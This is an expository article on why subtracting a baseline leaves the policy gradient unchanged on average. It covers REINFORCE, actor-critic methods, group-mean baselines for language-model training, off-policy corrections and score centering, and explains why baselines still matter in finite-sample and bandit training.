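# Baseline invariance of policy gradients and the reward information an actor receives

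## What does an actor learn from, and what is a baseline?

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy-gradient method tries out an adjustable rule for choosing actions, then changes the rule's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Value-based methods work less directly, by estimating how much reward each action will bring and choosing actions based on those estimates. Engineers use policy gradients to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and in the later stages of training large language models.

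Nearly every practical policy gradient method subtracts a quantity, called the baseline, from the reward before updating the system's parameters. A baseline of any size leaves the average update unchanged, as long as it does not depend on which action the system took. The proof is short and undisputed, but its consequences are less settled. Engineers can remove the general level of reward from the training signal without changing the average update, so it is not obvious that a system trained this way ever learns that level.

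### The basic quantities, with numbers

Suppose a robot collects parcels in a warehouse. It starts in a hall, where it can take a letter for 4 points or walk to a storeroom for no points. In the storeroom, it can take a crate for 10 points or a box for 5. The episode ends when the robot takes an item.

The hall and the storeroom are *states*, the things the robot can do in them are *actions*, and the points are *rewards*. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

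Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9. If the robot walks to the storeroom and takes the crate, its return is 10 counted from the storeroom and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 counted from the hall.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives each action a probability in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the *actor* is the neural network that computes these probabilities. Suppose the robot's policy currently chooses the letter or the storeroom with probability 0.5 each, and in the storeroom takes the crate with probability 0.6 and the box with probability 0.4.

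*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the standard definitions of three further quantities that describe how well this policy does. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. For the storeroom, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, so walking to the storeroom is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The *advantage* A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

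| State | Action | π(a\|s) | Q(s,a) | V(s) | A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | take the letter | 0.5 | 4 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| Hall | walk to the storeroom | 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.6 | +1.6 |
| Storeroom | take the crate | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Storeroom | take the box | 0.4 | 5 | 8 | −3 |

Within a state, the advantages weighted by action probability average to zero (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0), because V is the weighted average of Q. The values depend on the policy as well as the warehouse. If the robot always took the crate, the storeroom would be worth 10 rather than 8, and the walk there would be worth 9 rather than 7.2, even with the warehouse unchanged.

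### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

Training aims to raise J(θ), the expected return from the start of an episode, where θ stands for the actor's parameters. To climb, the algorithm needs the slope of J with respect to θ. The difficulty is that a change in θ alters the robot's choices and also, through them, the states it meets later. The policy gradient theorem gets round this. It equates the slope with an average, over the states and actions that the policy itself produces, of the score times the return:

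∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ]

The *score*, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes action a more probable in state s. The formula contains no derivative of the state distribution, so a program can estimate the right-hand side by running the policy and averaging over the samples. The data must come from the policy being trained, and methods that meet this requirement are called *on-policy*. Lehmann states the theorem with Q(s,a) where the formula above has the return, and the two versions are equal in expectation. His proof covers γ = 1, but a discounted problem reduces to that case if the discount is multiplied into the rewards. Strictly, this adds a factor γᵗ to the update at step t, which common implementations omit.

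The storeroom is small enough to check by hand. A single parameter θ can set the probability of the crate through the logistic function, so a higher θ makes the crate more likely. At a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.4 for the crate and −0.6 for the box. The average of score times return is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × 5 = 1.2, which equals the slope of the storeroom's expected return with respect to θ.

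The oldest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, coined the name as an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the update rule term by term:

change in a weight = learning rate × (r − b) × score

Here r is the reward and b is the baseline, which was part of the algorithm from the start. Williams required only that b be independent of the network's output, given its weights and its input. Under that condition, he proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward when all weights share one learning rate. In his version for longer episodes, one reward arrives at the end and multiplies the sum of the scores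 from every step. Later versions weight each action only by the reward that follows it. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, explains that the terms for earlier rewards have zero mean, so they only add noise to the update.

A baseline b(s) for the storeroom might be 8, its state value. The crate then counts as +2 and the box as −3, and the average update is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × (−3) = 1.2, the same as without a baseline. A baseline of 100, far above either reward, also gives 1.2.

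A baseline can reverse the direction of an individual update. Without one, a robot that takes the box multiplies a score of −0.6 by a reward of 5, and the result, −3, makes the box more likely next time, even though it is the worse choice. With a baseline of 8, the same event gives +1.8 and makes the crate more likely. Williams described a similar case, a single unit with two possible outputs and a reward that is always positive. With b = 0, the unit performs a biased random walk and has some chance of settling permanently on the worse output. With any b between the two rewards, every step favors the better output. His theorem holds for all baselines, so it can't be used to rank them, and he relied on simulations for the claim that a baseline that tracks recent reward can greatly speed up learning.

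### Actor and critic

The usual baseline is the state value V(s), which turns the weight on each action into an estimate of its advantage. The algorithm does not know V(s), so it has to learn an estimate. It does this by training a network, the *critic*, to predict expected return. The critic's predictions then help to train the actor.

In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis compare this arrangement with two simpler ones. Actor-only methods such as REINFORCE estimate the gradient directly from experience. These estimates can have high variance, and the methods discard them each time the policy changes. Critic-only methods learn values and derive a policy from them, often without a guarantee that the policy will be good. In an actor-critic method, the critic accumulates experience across episodes, and the actor uses the critic's estimates to update the policy in the direction of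 the gradient.

Konda and Tsitsiklis also noticed that the gradient depends on the action values only through their inner products with the scores (that is, the average of value times score over the states and actions visited). The critic therefore needs to get right only the part of the value function that lies in the space spanned by the scores, and the actor's parameterisation determines that space.

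In their algorithms actor and critic have separate parameters. Lehmann notes that in practice the two may share some. In a shared design, a common stack of layers turns the observation into a *representation*, the internal features from which one output layer computes action probabilities and another computes the value estimate. The two designs differ a good deal for present purposes. With shared layers, the critic's prediction errors reshape the features that the actor uses, so information about the level of return has an open road into the actor's network. With separate networks that road is closed, and whatever the actor contains about reward must have come through its own updates or from its starting weights. (Whether actors trained separately end up encoding value anyway is an empirical matter.)

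### The path of one reward

A3C, which Lehmann treats as the archetypal actor-critic algorithm, has explicit steps that make it easy to follow a single reward through the algorithm. Suppose the robot walks to the storeroom, takes the crate and receives 10 points, and the critic's current predictions, 8 for the storeroom and 5.6 for the hall, are accurate.

The program works backwards from the end of the episode, computing a return of 10 for the storeroom and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the hall. Subtracting the critic's predictions gives differences of 2 and 3.4. The square of each difference is the critic's loss, so the critic's predictions for both states move up a little. Each difference is also the actor's advantage estimate, which the program multiplies by the score of the action taken. In the storeroom this gives 2 × 0.4, and the hall is handled the same way. The 3.4 is well above the true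 advantage of walking to the storeroom, 1.6, because this time the robot went on to take the crate. Had it taken the box, the difference would have been 4.5 − 5.6 = −1.1, and over many episodes the two outcomes average out to 1.6.

Reward enters the actor's update only through a multiplier, the advantage estimate, which the program treats as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. OpenAI's sample code shows this for the simplest case, without a critic. The policy network's input layer has one entry per component of the observation, and its output layer has one entry per action. The loss function multiplies the log-probability of each action by a weight, and reward is used only to compute the weights. So in the standard setup the actor has no input for reward, and reward plays no part in its computations after training stops. In other setups, a designer can add the previous reward to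 the observation, or a video game may display a running score on the screen that the network takes as input. Reward is then part of the state, like anything else the actor might observe.

The two networks use the same return in different ways. The critic is trained by regression to predict the return from each state it visited, so its error depends directly on how high that return was. If every parcel in the storeroom became worth 1,000 points more, the critic's prediction there would have to rise by 1,000. The actor's training data contain no correct action to match, only the action it took and a weight that pushes the probability of that action up or down. OpenAI warns that the actor's loss does not measure performance. Its gradient is correct at the current parameters, but a falling loss does not indicate a better policy. A fall in the critic's squared error does mean a closer fit to the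 returns it was trained on.

### Prompts as states

The same scheme applies to language models, although the terms fit less well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) extends the notation of states, actions and policies to preference rewards, which come from judgements about which of several responses is better, and to objectives based on a verifier, a program that checks an answer.

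A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one could treat each token as an action. Often, though, the reward arrives only once, for the finished response, and every token receives the same weight. In that case, treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action is simpler and equivalent, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The episode then has one step, and the return is the reward.

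This also suggests a baseline that needs no critic, the *group-mean baseline*. A program can have the model answer the same prompt several times and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25, and the weights are +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every weight is zero, so this reward produces no update either for a problem the model has mastered or for one that is far beyond it. The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it is not fully independent of the action, but it estimates the same quantity as V(s), the policy's expected reward on that prompt.

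In the warehouse, the extra 1,000 points on both storeroom parcels would leave the average update to the storeroom choice at 1.2. In the hall, however, they would make walking to the storeroom far better than taking the letter. The level of return in a state therefore drops out of the actor's average update for the choice made there, but it can still affect the difference between actions in another state.

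## Why does subtracting a baseline leave the policy gradient unchanged?

In the storeroom, baselines of 0, 8 and 100 would all give an average update of 1.2, because the probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to one. An actor cannot make every action more likely at once, so when a baseline changes every action's weight by the same amount, the resulting changes to the update cancel on average.

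### The proof

Take a single state s and average the score over the policy's own actions there.

1. The average is Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s). The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, so this equals Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s).
2. The factor π(a|s) cancels, which leaves Σₐ ∇π(a|s).
3. A sum of derivatives is the derivative of the sum, so this equals ∇ Σₐ π(a|s).
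4. The probabilities sum to one for every setting of the parameters, so this is ∇1, which is zero.

A baseline b(s) is the same number for every action in s, so it factors out of the sum over actions and contributes b(s) × 0 = 0 to the average update. This holds whether or not b(s) is an accurate estimate of anything. The baseline can also change with the policy, as V(s) does, because the program treats it as a constant when computing the update.

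For continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, an integral replaces the sum, and step 3 needs an extra assumption. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, assume that the set of possible actions does not depend on the parameters. A policy that picks a number uniformly between 0 and θ violates this assumption. Its score is −1/θ for every number it can pick, so the average score is also −1/θ rather than zero. Gaussian policies, the usual choice for robots, satisfy the assumption.

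In an episode with many steps, the policy also influences which states come up. The proof deals with this by conditioning on the state at each step:

E[ b(sₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] = E[ b(sₜ) · E[ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) | sₜ ] ] = E[ b(sₜ) · 0 ] = 0

The four lines above show that the inner average, taken over actions with the state held fixed, is zero in every state. The average over states is therefore zero too, no matter how often each state occurs. This holds at every step of the episode, so the sum over steps is also zero.

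The baseline can also use information that the actor never receives. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for language models, which is that the extra information is independent of the next token given the text so far. In one of the paper's experiments, the model fills in a sudoku one cell at a time while the critic has the complete solution. The solution meets the condition because it was fixed before the model chose anything. Later tokens and the response's final reward do not meet it, because they can depend on the next token.

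Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but the spread of individual updates depends on the baseline. *ABC* (2026) gives a two-action example in which using the exact state value as the baseline increases that spread.

### Probability times advantage

An actor with a finite set of actions usually ends in a *softmax*. The network outputs one number zₖ, called a *logit*, for each action k, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

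π(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating log π(a) with respect to zₖ gives 1 − π(k) if the sampled action a is k, and −π(k) if it is any other action. Write 1[a=k] for a quantity that is 1 when a is k and 0 otherwise. The average gradient on the logit of action k is then

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) (1[a=k] − π(k)) = π(k) Q(k) − π(k) Σₐ π(a) Q(a) = π(k) (Q(k) − V) = π(k) A(k)

The state value V appears in this calculation even though we subtracted no baseline. It comes from the softmax, because raising one logit lowers the probability of every other action. The average update of REINFORCE without a baseline therefore depends on advantages alone, like the update of an actor-critic algorithm with a perfect critic.

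In the storeroom, the formula gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the crate's logit and 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2 for the box's. The updates to the logits always sum to zero because the advantages average to zero under the policy. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) considers 100 actions, where one earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. If the best action has probability p, the update to its logit is p(1 − p), and the update to the logit of any other action a is −π(a)p. When all actions start with equal probability, the updates are +0.0099 for the best action and −0.0001 for each of the other 99.

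The logits are only the last layer of the actor, but the chain rule carries the result back to every parameter. The average update from state s is

Σₖ π(k|s) A(s,k) ∇zₖ(s)

where ∇zₖ(s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the k-th logit. The features in the earlier layers therefore also change, on average, only in response to probabilities and advantages. If the same amount is added to every action value in s, none of these terms changes.

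For example, a state might have two equally likely actions, with a reward of 10 for the first and 12 for the second. The score for the second logit is +0.5 when the actor takes the second action and −0.5 when it takes the first.

| Baseline | Update after the second action | Update after the first action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 × 0.5 = +6 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5 | +0.5 |
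| 1000 | (−988) × 0.5 = −494 | (−990) × (−0.5) = +495 | +0.5 |

The softmax formula gives the same answer, 0.5 × (12 − 11) = 0.5. With a baseline of 1000, the better action becomes much less likely each time the actor tries it and much more likely each time the actor tries the other action. The average update is still exactly right, but an algorithm would need a great many samples to estimate it.

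### Baselines that depend on the sampled action

If the baseline in this example is the action's own value, 10 for the first action and 12 for the second, every weight is zero and the actor learns nothing. In general, subtracting a baseline b(s,a) removes the average of b(s,a) times the score from the gradient. This average is the policy gradient for an imaginary task whose action values are b(s,a), so it is the entire gradient when b equals Q.

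One remedy is to add the missing part back. The average of b(s,a) times the score equals Σₐ b(s,a) ∇π(a|s), and a program can compute this sum from b and π over all actions, not just the sampled one. With b equal to Q in the example, the sampled part is zero and the correction is 12 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.25 = 0.5, which restores the gradient. If b is only a learned approximation to Q, its errors cancel between the subtraction and the correction. Statisticians call a quantity subtracted this way a *control variate*, and Wu and colleagues cite Q-Prop as an earlier reinforcement-learning method with a control variate that depends on the action.

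Wu and colleagues avoid the need for a correction by using the structure of the action. Given the state, many robot policies choose a number for each joint independently. The log-probability of the whole action is then a sum with one term per joint. The baseline for joint i may depend on the state and on what all the other joints did, because the average score for joint i is still zero when those are held fixed. The same applies to a team of agents if each agent's action is treated as one component.

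A natural baseline of this kind is the action value averaged over joint i's possible actions, with the other joints' actions held fixed. Subtracting it removes the effect of chance in the other joints' actions. Wu and colleagues reported faster learning on standard control benchmarks, on opening a door with a simulated five-fingered hand, and on an artificial task with 2,000 action dimensions.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that reported gains of this kind came from the baselines. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into components and measured each on common benchmarks. Learned baselines that depended on both state and action did not reduce the variance more than a state-dependent baseline did. They then read the code released with earlier papers and found that subtle departures from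 the published methods explained the improvements. Their findings cast doubt on the benefit of these baselines but do not affect the algebra. The benefit could still be real when the action has thousands of independent parts, because for each part, the others contribute most of the noise.

### Group means that include the response's own reward

The group-mean baseline for language models also breaks the rule. An alternative that follows it is the *leave-one-out baseline*, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Given the prompt, those responses are independent of the one being scored, so the proof applies.

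The two differ less than one might expect. Let G be the number of responses, Rᵢ the reward of response i, R̄ the group mean and bᵢ the leave-one-out mean. The group mean is R̄ = (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, and subtracting it from Rᵢ gives

Rᵢ − R̄ = ((G − 1)/G) · (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

Using the group mean instead of the leave-one-out baseline shrinks every weight by the same factor. In the earlier case of four answers with one correct, the leave-one-out weights are +1 for the correct answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. Multiplying them by 3/4 gives the group-mean weights, +0.75 and −0.25. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that the learning rate absorbs this factor, so the two methods are equivalent in practice.

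This shrinkage is a milder form of what happens when b = Q, which removes the gradient entirely. The response's own reward makes up 1/G of the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes 1/G of the gradient. That is less than 2 percent for a group of 64, but it is the whole gradient for a group of one, because the mean is then the response's own reward.

This equivalence holds only for subtraction. GRPO, the algorithm that popularized group means for language models, originally also divided the weights by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. That divisor varies from group to group, so no single learning rate can compensate for it.

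### Actions from another policy

The proof averages the score over the probabilities π(a|s), so it holds only if the actions come from the policy being trained. Suppose instead that a different policy, μ, takes the first action 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, while the actor still gives each action a probability of 0.5. The average score on the second logit is then 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4, so subtracting a baseline b adds 0.4b to that logit's average update.

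With rewards of 10 and 12 and no baseline, the average update on the second logit is 0.9 × 10 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 12 × 0.5 = −3.9. The actor learns to avoid the better action because the data contain so few examples of it. A baseline of 1000 gives +396.1, which has the right sign but is nearly 800 times too large. The sign changes at a baseline of 9.75, so the baseline determines which action the actor learns to prefer.

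*Importance sampling* corrects this exactly by multiplying each sample by the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s), which is 5/9 for the first action and 5 for the second. The average score is then zero again, and the average update is +0.5 for any baseline. The method works only if μ gives some probability to every action that π might take. It also becomes erratic for long responses, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If π makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent more likely than μ did, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000.

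Engineers therefore usually cap the ratios or apply them token by token, but capping makes the update depend on the baseline again. With a cap of 2 in the example, the average weighted score is −0.15, and the update without a baseline is −1.3, again in the wrong direction.

Language-model training rarely meets the on-policy condition exactly. Typically, one program generates the responses while another computes the updates, and the generating program may use weights that are several updates old. Even when the weights are identical, rounding can make the two programs produce different results. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

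*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive baseline pushes the actor's policy π away from the policy μ that generated the data, and a negative one pulls it closer. The loss that the algorithm minimizes contains the term −c · KL(μ‖π), where c is the baseline and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(μ‖π) measures how far π is from μ. When the two policies coincide, the gradient of this term is zero, so the baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, as in the ordinary on-policy case.

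They also trained Llama 3 8B, a language model, on grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It learned from a fixed set of responses that the original model had generated. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved the model at first, then made it worse until most of its responses lacked a recognizable final answer. Le Roux and colleagues attributed this to the wrong answers. The algorithm can keep lowering the probability of a bad response in a fixed dataset indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. On-policy training limits this effect because the model stops generating responses that have become improbable.

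Their own algorithm multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by the importance ratio, capped at 1, so a wrong answer affects the update less as it becomes unlikely. The baseline then sets the balance between right and wrong answers. If half of the answers are right, a baseline of 0.7 gives them weights of +0.3 and −1.7, as though only 15 percent were right. Test accuracy was highest when this effective share was around 10 to 20 percent, whether the actual share was 10 or 50 percent. In both datasets, the best baseline was therefore higher than the usual choice, the average reward.

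*Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) moves the baseline the other way, to slightly below the group mean. As *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains, this shift puts more weight on good responses and pushes less hard against bad ones. It is equivalent to adding some imitation of the policy that generated the data, which keeps the actor near the responses in the data.

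The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Le Roux and colleagues already limit the damage from wrong answers with the capped ratio, so they can give those answers more weight. Without that protection, there is more reason to keep an algorithm close to its data. In either case, the baseline changes what the actor learns, which it could not do on-policy.

### Score centering

If the average score is not zero, a program can subtract the average from the score. Marek and Ryabinin introduced this method as *score centering*. They start from a split of the average update at a given point in the text:

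average of reward × score = (average reward) × (average score) + covariance of reward and score

All averages are over the policy that generated the data. The first term is called *drift* and the second *signal*. Only the signal depends on which token led to which reward. In the example, the average reward under μ is 10.2, so the drift is 10.2 × (−0.4) = −4.08. The signal is +0.18, and the two add up to the −3.9 found above. The drift pulls the actor towards μ with a strength proportional to the average reward, so the average reward now affects the actor.

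Subtracting −0.4 from the scores turns +0.5 and −0.5 into +0.9 and −0.1. The new scores average to zero under μ, so a baseline again has no effect.

| Average update on the second logit | b = 0 | b = 11 | b = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's own actions (0.5/0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Data from μ (0.9/0.1), uncorrected | −3.9 | +0.5 | +396.1 |
| Data from μ, exact ratios | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
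| Data from μ, ratios capped at 2 | −1.3 | +0.35 | +148.7 |
| Data from μ, centered scores | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

Score centering restores the invariance, but it gives +0.18 instead of the on-policy gradient of +0.5. For a softmax, the centered update on the logit of action k is μ(k) times the action's advantage under μ, which is the on-policy formula with μ in place of the policy being trained. Subtracting the average reward under μ, 10.2, from the rewards also gives +0.18. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that centering the reward and centering the score lead to the same gradient, which is generally a biased estimate of the on-policy gradient.

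Centering the score is attractive because it needs no critic. Partway through a response, the right reward baseline is the expected reward given the text so far, which a critic would have to estimate. The average score is a sum over possible next tokens, whose probabilities are already available. Marek and Ryabinin found that storing the 128 most probable tokens at each position was enough.

A group mean does not solve the problem, because it is one number for the whole response. A half-written answer has an expected reward above the group mean if it is going well and below it if it already contains a mistake. Drift therefore pulls the actor towards the generating policy in the first case and pushes it away in the second, whether or not the next token affects the outcome. So in ordinary language-model training, the actor's average update does contain some information about how good a state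 is. That information takes the form of a push towards or away from the generating policy, and the size of the push depends on how far the two policies have diverged.

Marek and Ryabinin tested whether such pushes matter by training a small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while slightly perturbing the weights in the program that generated the responses. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable with group-centered rewards, even though the two have the same average gradient on-policy apart from the factor (G − 1)/G. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the actor drifts towards the distorted copy of itself that generates the responses, and the next copy is made from the drifted actor.

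In a larger test on a 30-billion-parameter model, with very coarse rounding in the generating program, score centering reached 30 percent training accuracy. Capped importance ratios reached 12 percent, and every other method stayed below 5 percent. With milder rounding, uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe to imitate longer training with smaller errors, so the margins are weak evidence of how much the methods would differ in a typical run.

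A program that already subtracts a group mean may also need score centering, depending on how it applies the ratios. Han and Hu show that centering has no effect when a single ratio, capped or not, applies to the whole response. The average weighted score is then the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels because the group-centered rewards sum to zero. With a separate capped ratio for each token, the average varies with the preceding text and no longer cancels, so omitting the centering introduces a bias.

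Score centering cannot correct for what happens after the current token. The data show how well a token turned out when μ wrote the rest of the response, but the actor might continue differently. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that the method can fail once the actor has moved far from μ, especially in tasks where each action changes the situations that follow. The paper adds a penalty on the distance between the two policies. The penalty and capped ratios together raised the score on AppWorld, a tool-use benchmark, by 14.3 percent over score centering alone.

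## What reward information does a single sampled update carry?

The invariance holds on average, but training uses a finite number of sampled actions. Each sampled update still depends on the level of reward, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the score to the update. These additions average out over many samples, but any particular set of samples leaves a remainder.

If the policy stays fixed, the useful part of the summed update grows in proportion to the number of samples n, while the noise typically grows in proportion to √n. In the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 12, the useful part becomes as large as the noise after about 121 samples without a baseline, and about 978,000 with a baseline of 1000.

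In practice the policy changes, and each update affects which actions the actor samples next. The consequences are clearest in a *bandit*, a task with a single state and one-step episodes, whose actions are called *arms*. If three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the weight r − b on a sampled arm depends on the baseline b as follows.

| Baseline | Best arm (1) | Second arm (0.7) | Worst arm (0) |
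|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

Whichever arm the actor samples, even the worst one, becomes more likely with the low baseline and less likely with the high baseline. The average update is the same in every row, but an actor that samples the worst arm several consecutive times will end up with a very different policy depending on the baseline.

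### Baselines with equal variance

The usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to reduce the variance of the updates. The baseline that reduces it most is the average reward weighted by the squared length of the score:

b* = E[ r · ‖∇ log π(a)‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log π(a)‖² ]

The variance-minimizing baseline b* is generally not the state value. For two arms that pay 1 and 0, with probability p on the better arm, b* is 1 − p while the state value is p. *ABC* gives the variance as p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the state value, so the state value gives higher variance than no baseline whenever p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9 the variance is 64 times higher, because b* is 0.1 and using no baseline is the same as using 0, which is much closer to b* than 0.9 is. If variance were all that mattered, the state value, which is the standard baseline, would be a poor choice for an actor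 that has nearly solved this task.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separates a baseline's effect on variance from its other effects. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε always give equal variance, and any difference between them in training must have another cause.

They used the three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that strongly favored the worst arm. The best arm began with a probability of about 0.6 percent, the second with 12 percent and the worst with 88 percent. The algorithm was *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy, it adds

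step size × (r − b)/π(a)

to the logit of the sampled arm and leaves the others alone. The division by π(a) makes the steps for rare actions very large.

With ε = 1/2, the two baselines produced clearly different results over 15 runs each. Policies trained with the lower baseline quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the second arm. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the second arm. With the state value as the baseline, every run reached the best arm, but so slowly that a larger set of 40 runs needed twice as many steps.

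Chung and colleagues call a low baseline *committal* because it raises the probability of whatever action the actor just took, so the actor is likely to repeat it. A high baseline is *non-committal*. It lowers that probability, which leaves the actor more likely to try other actions. They also show why the state value tends to be a baseline of the safer, non-committal kind. As training goes on, the score vector usually gets shorter for high-reward actions, which pushes b* below the average reward and makes the state value high relative to b*.

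The effect depends a good deal on the starting policy. When the policy started with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline and the state value both did very well, and only the low baseline still led some runs to the wrong arm. Smaller step sizes also weakened the effect.

### How a run can settle on the worse arm

The simplest example of failure has two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1. Each time the actor samples the worse arm, that arm gets a weight of +1. With natural policy gradient, a step size of 1 and even odds at the start, one pull of the worse arm cuts the better arm's probability from 50 to 12 percent. A second pull cuts it to 4 percent and a third to 1.5 percent. The actor has about a 41 percent chance of never trying the better arm, however long training lasts.

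Chung and colleagues ran this bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent. They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the actor has a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever.

A baseline of −1 with rewards of 1 and 0 gives the same weights as no baseline with rewards of 2 and 1. So adding one point to both rewards can turn a reliable training run into one that sometimes fails, even though it changes neither the average update nor the ranking of the arms. Any fixed baseline between the two rewards prevents the failure, as in Williams's two-output example.

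In this two-armed case, lower variance would also have fixed the problem, since the minimum-variance baseline makes every update identical and correct. The three-armed bandit separates the two explanations. Chung and colleagues proved that, on this bandit, natural policy gradient can converge to a suboptimal policy with positive probability when it uses the minimum-variance baseline, but converges to the best policy with probability 1 when it uses a different baseline with higher variance. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and each pull of the second arm then makes that arm more likely. The successful baseline lies between 0.7 and 1, like the 0.85 in the table, so every update raises the best arm relative to the others. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards, so the theorem is more a counterexample to the variance explanation than a practical method.

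The proofs of failure apply to natural policy gradient. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the two-armed case converges in probability to the better arm with any bounded baseline. With a baseline of −1, an ordinary update after a pull of the worse arm moves the parameter by the step size times p, the probability of the better arm, so the moves shrink as the better arm becomes rare. Natural policy gradient cancels that shrinkage. The ordinary policy gradient can still converge very slowly, and they found that in practice runs with a negative baseline could stay near the worse arm for a long time.

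The evidence from longer tasks is more mixed. Chung and colleagues tested a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 next to the starting room and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With natural policy gradient, low baselines made policies deterministic sooner and lowered their returns. At ε = −1, the actor ended up reaching no goal. With the ordinary gradient, baselines above and below b* performed about equally. When the researchers scaled ε to the size of the action values, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but earned less.

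Sampling from another policy can also break the cycle. Natural policy gradient converges to the best arm for any bounded baseline if the sampling policy gives every action enough probability and exact importance ratios correct the updates. The smallest sampling probability can fall towards zero, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

### Why the state value helps

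Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, studied how a state value baseline helps natural policy gradient, if not by minimizing variance. They proved that with the exact state value as the baseline, the algorithm converges to the best policy with probability 1, and its shortfall in expected reward after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With positive rewards and no baseline, it has a positive probability of failing to converge to the best policy.

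Variance cannot explain the difference, because it can grow without limit in both cases as an action's probability approaches zero. For each action, it contains the term r(a)²/π(a) without a baseline and (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with the state value V as the baseline.

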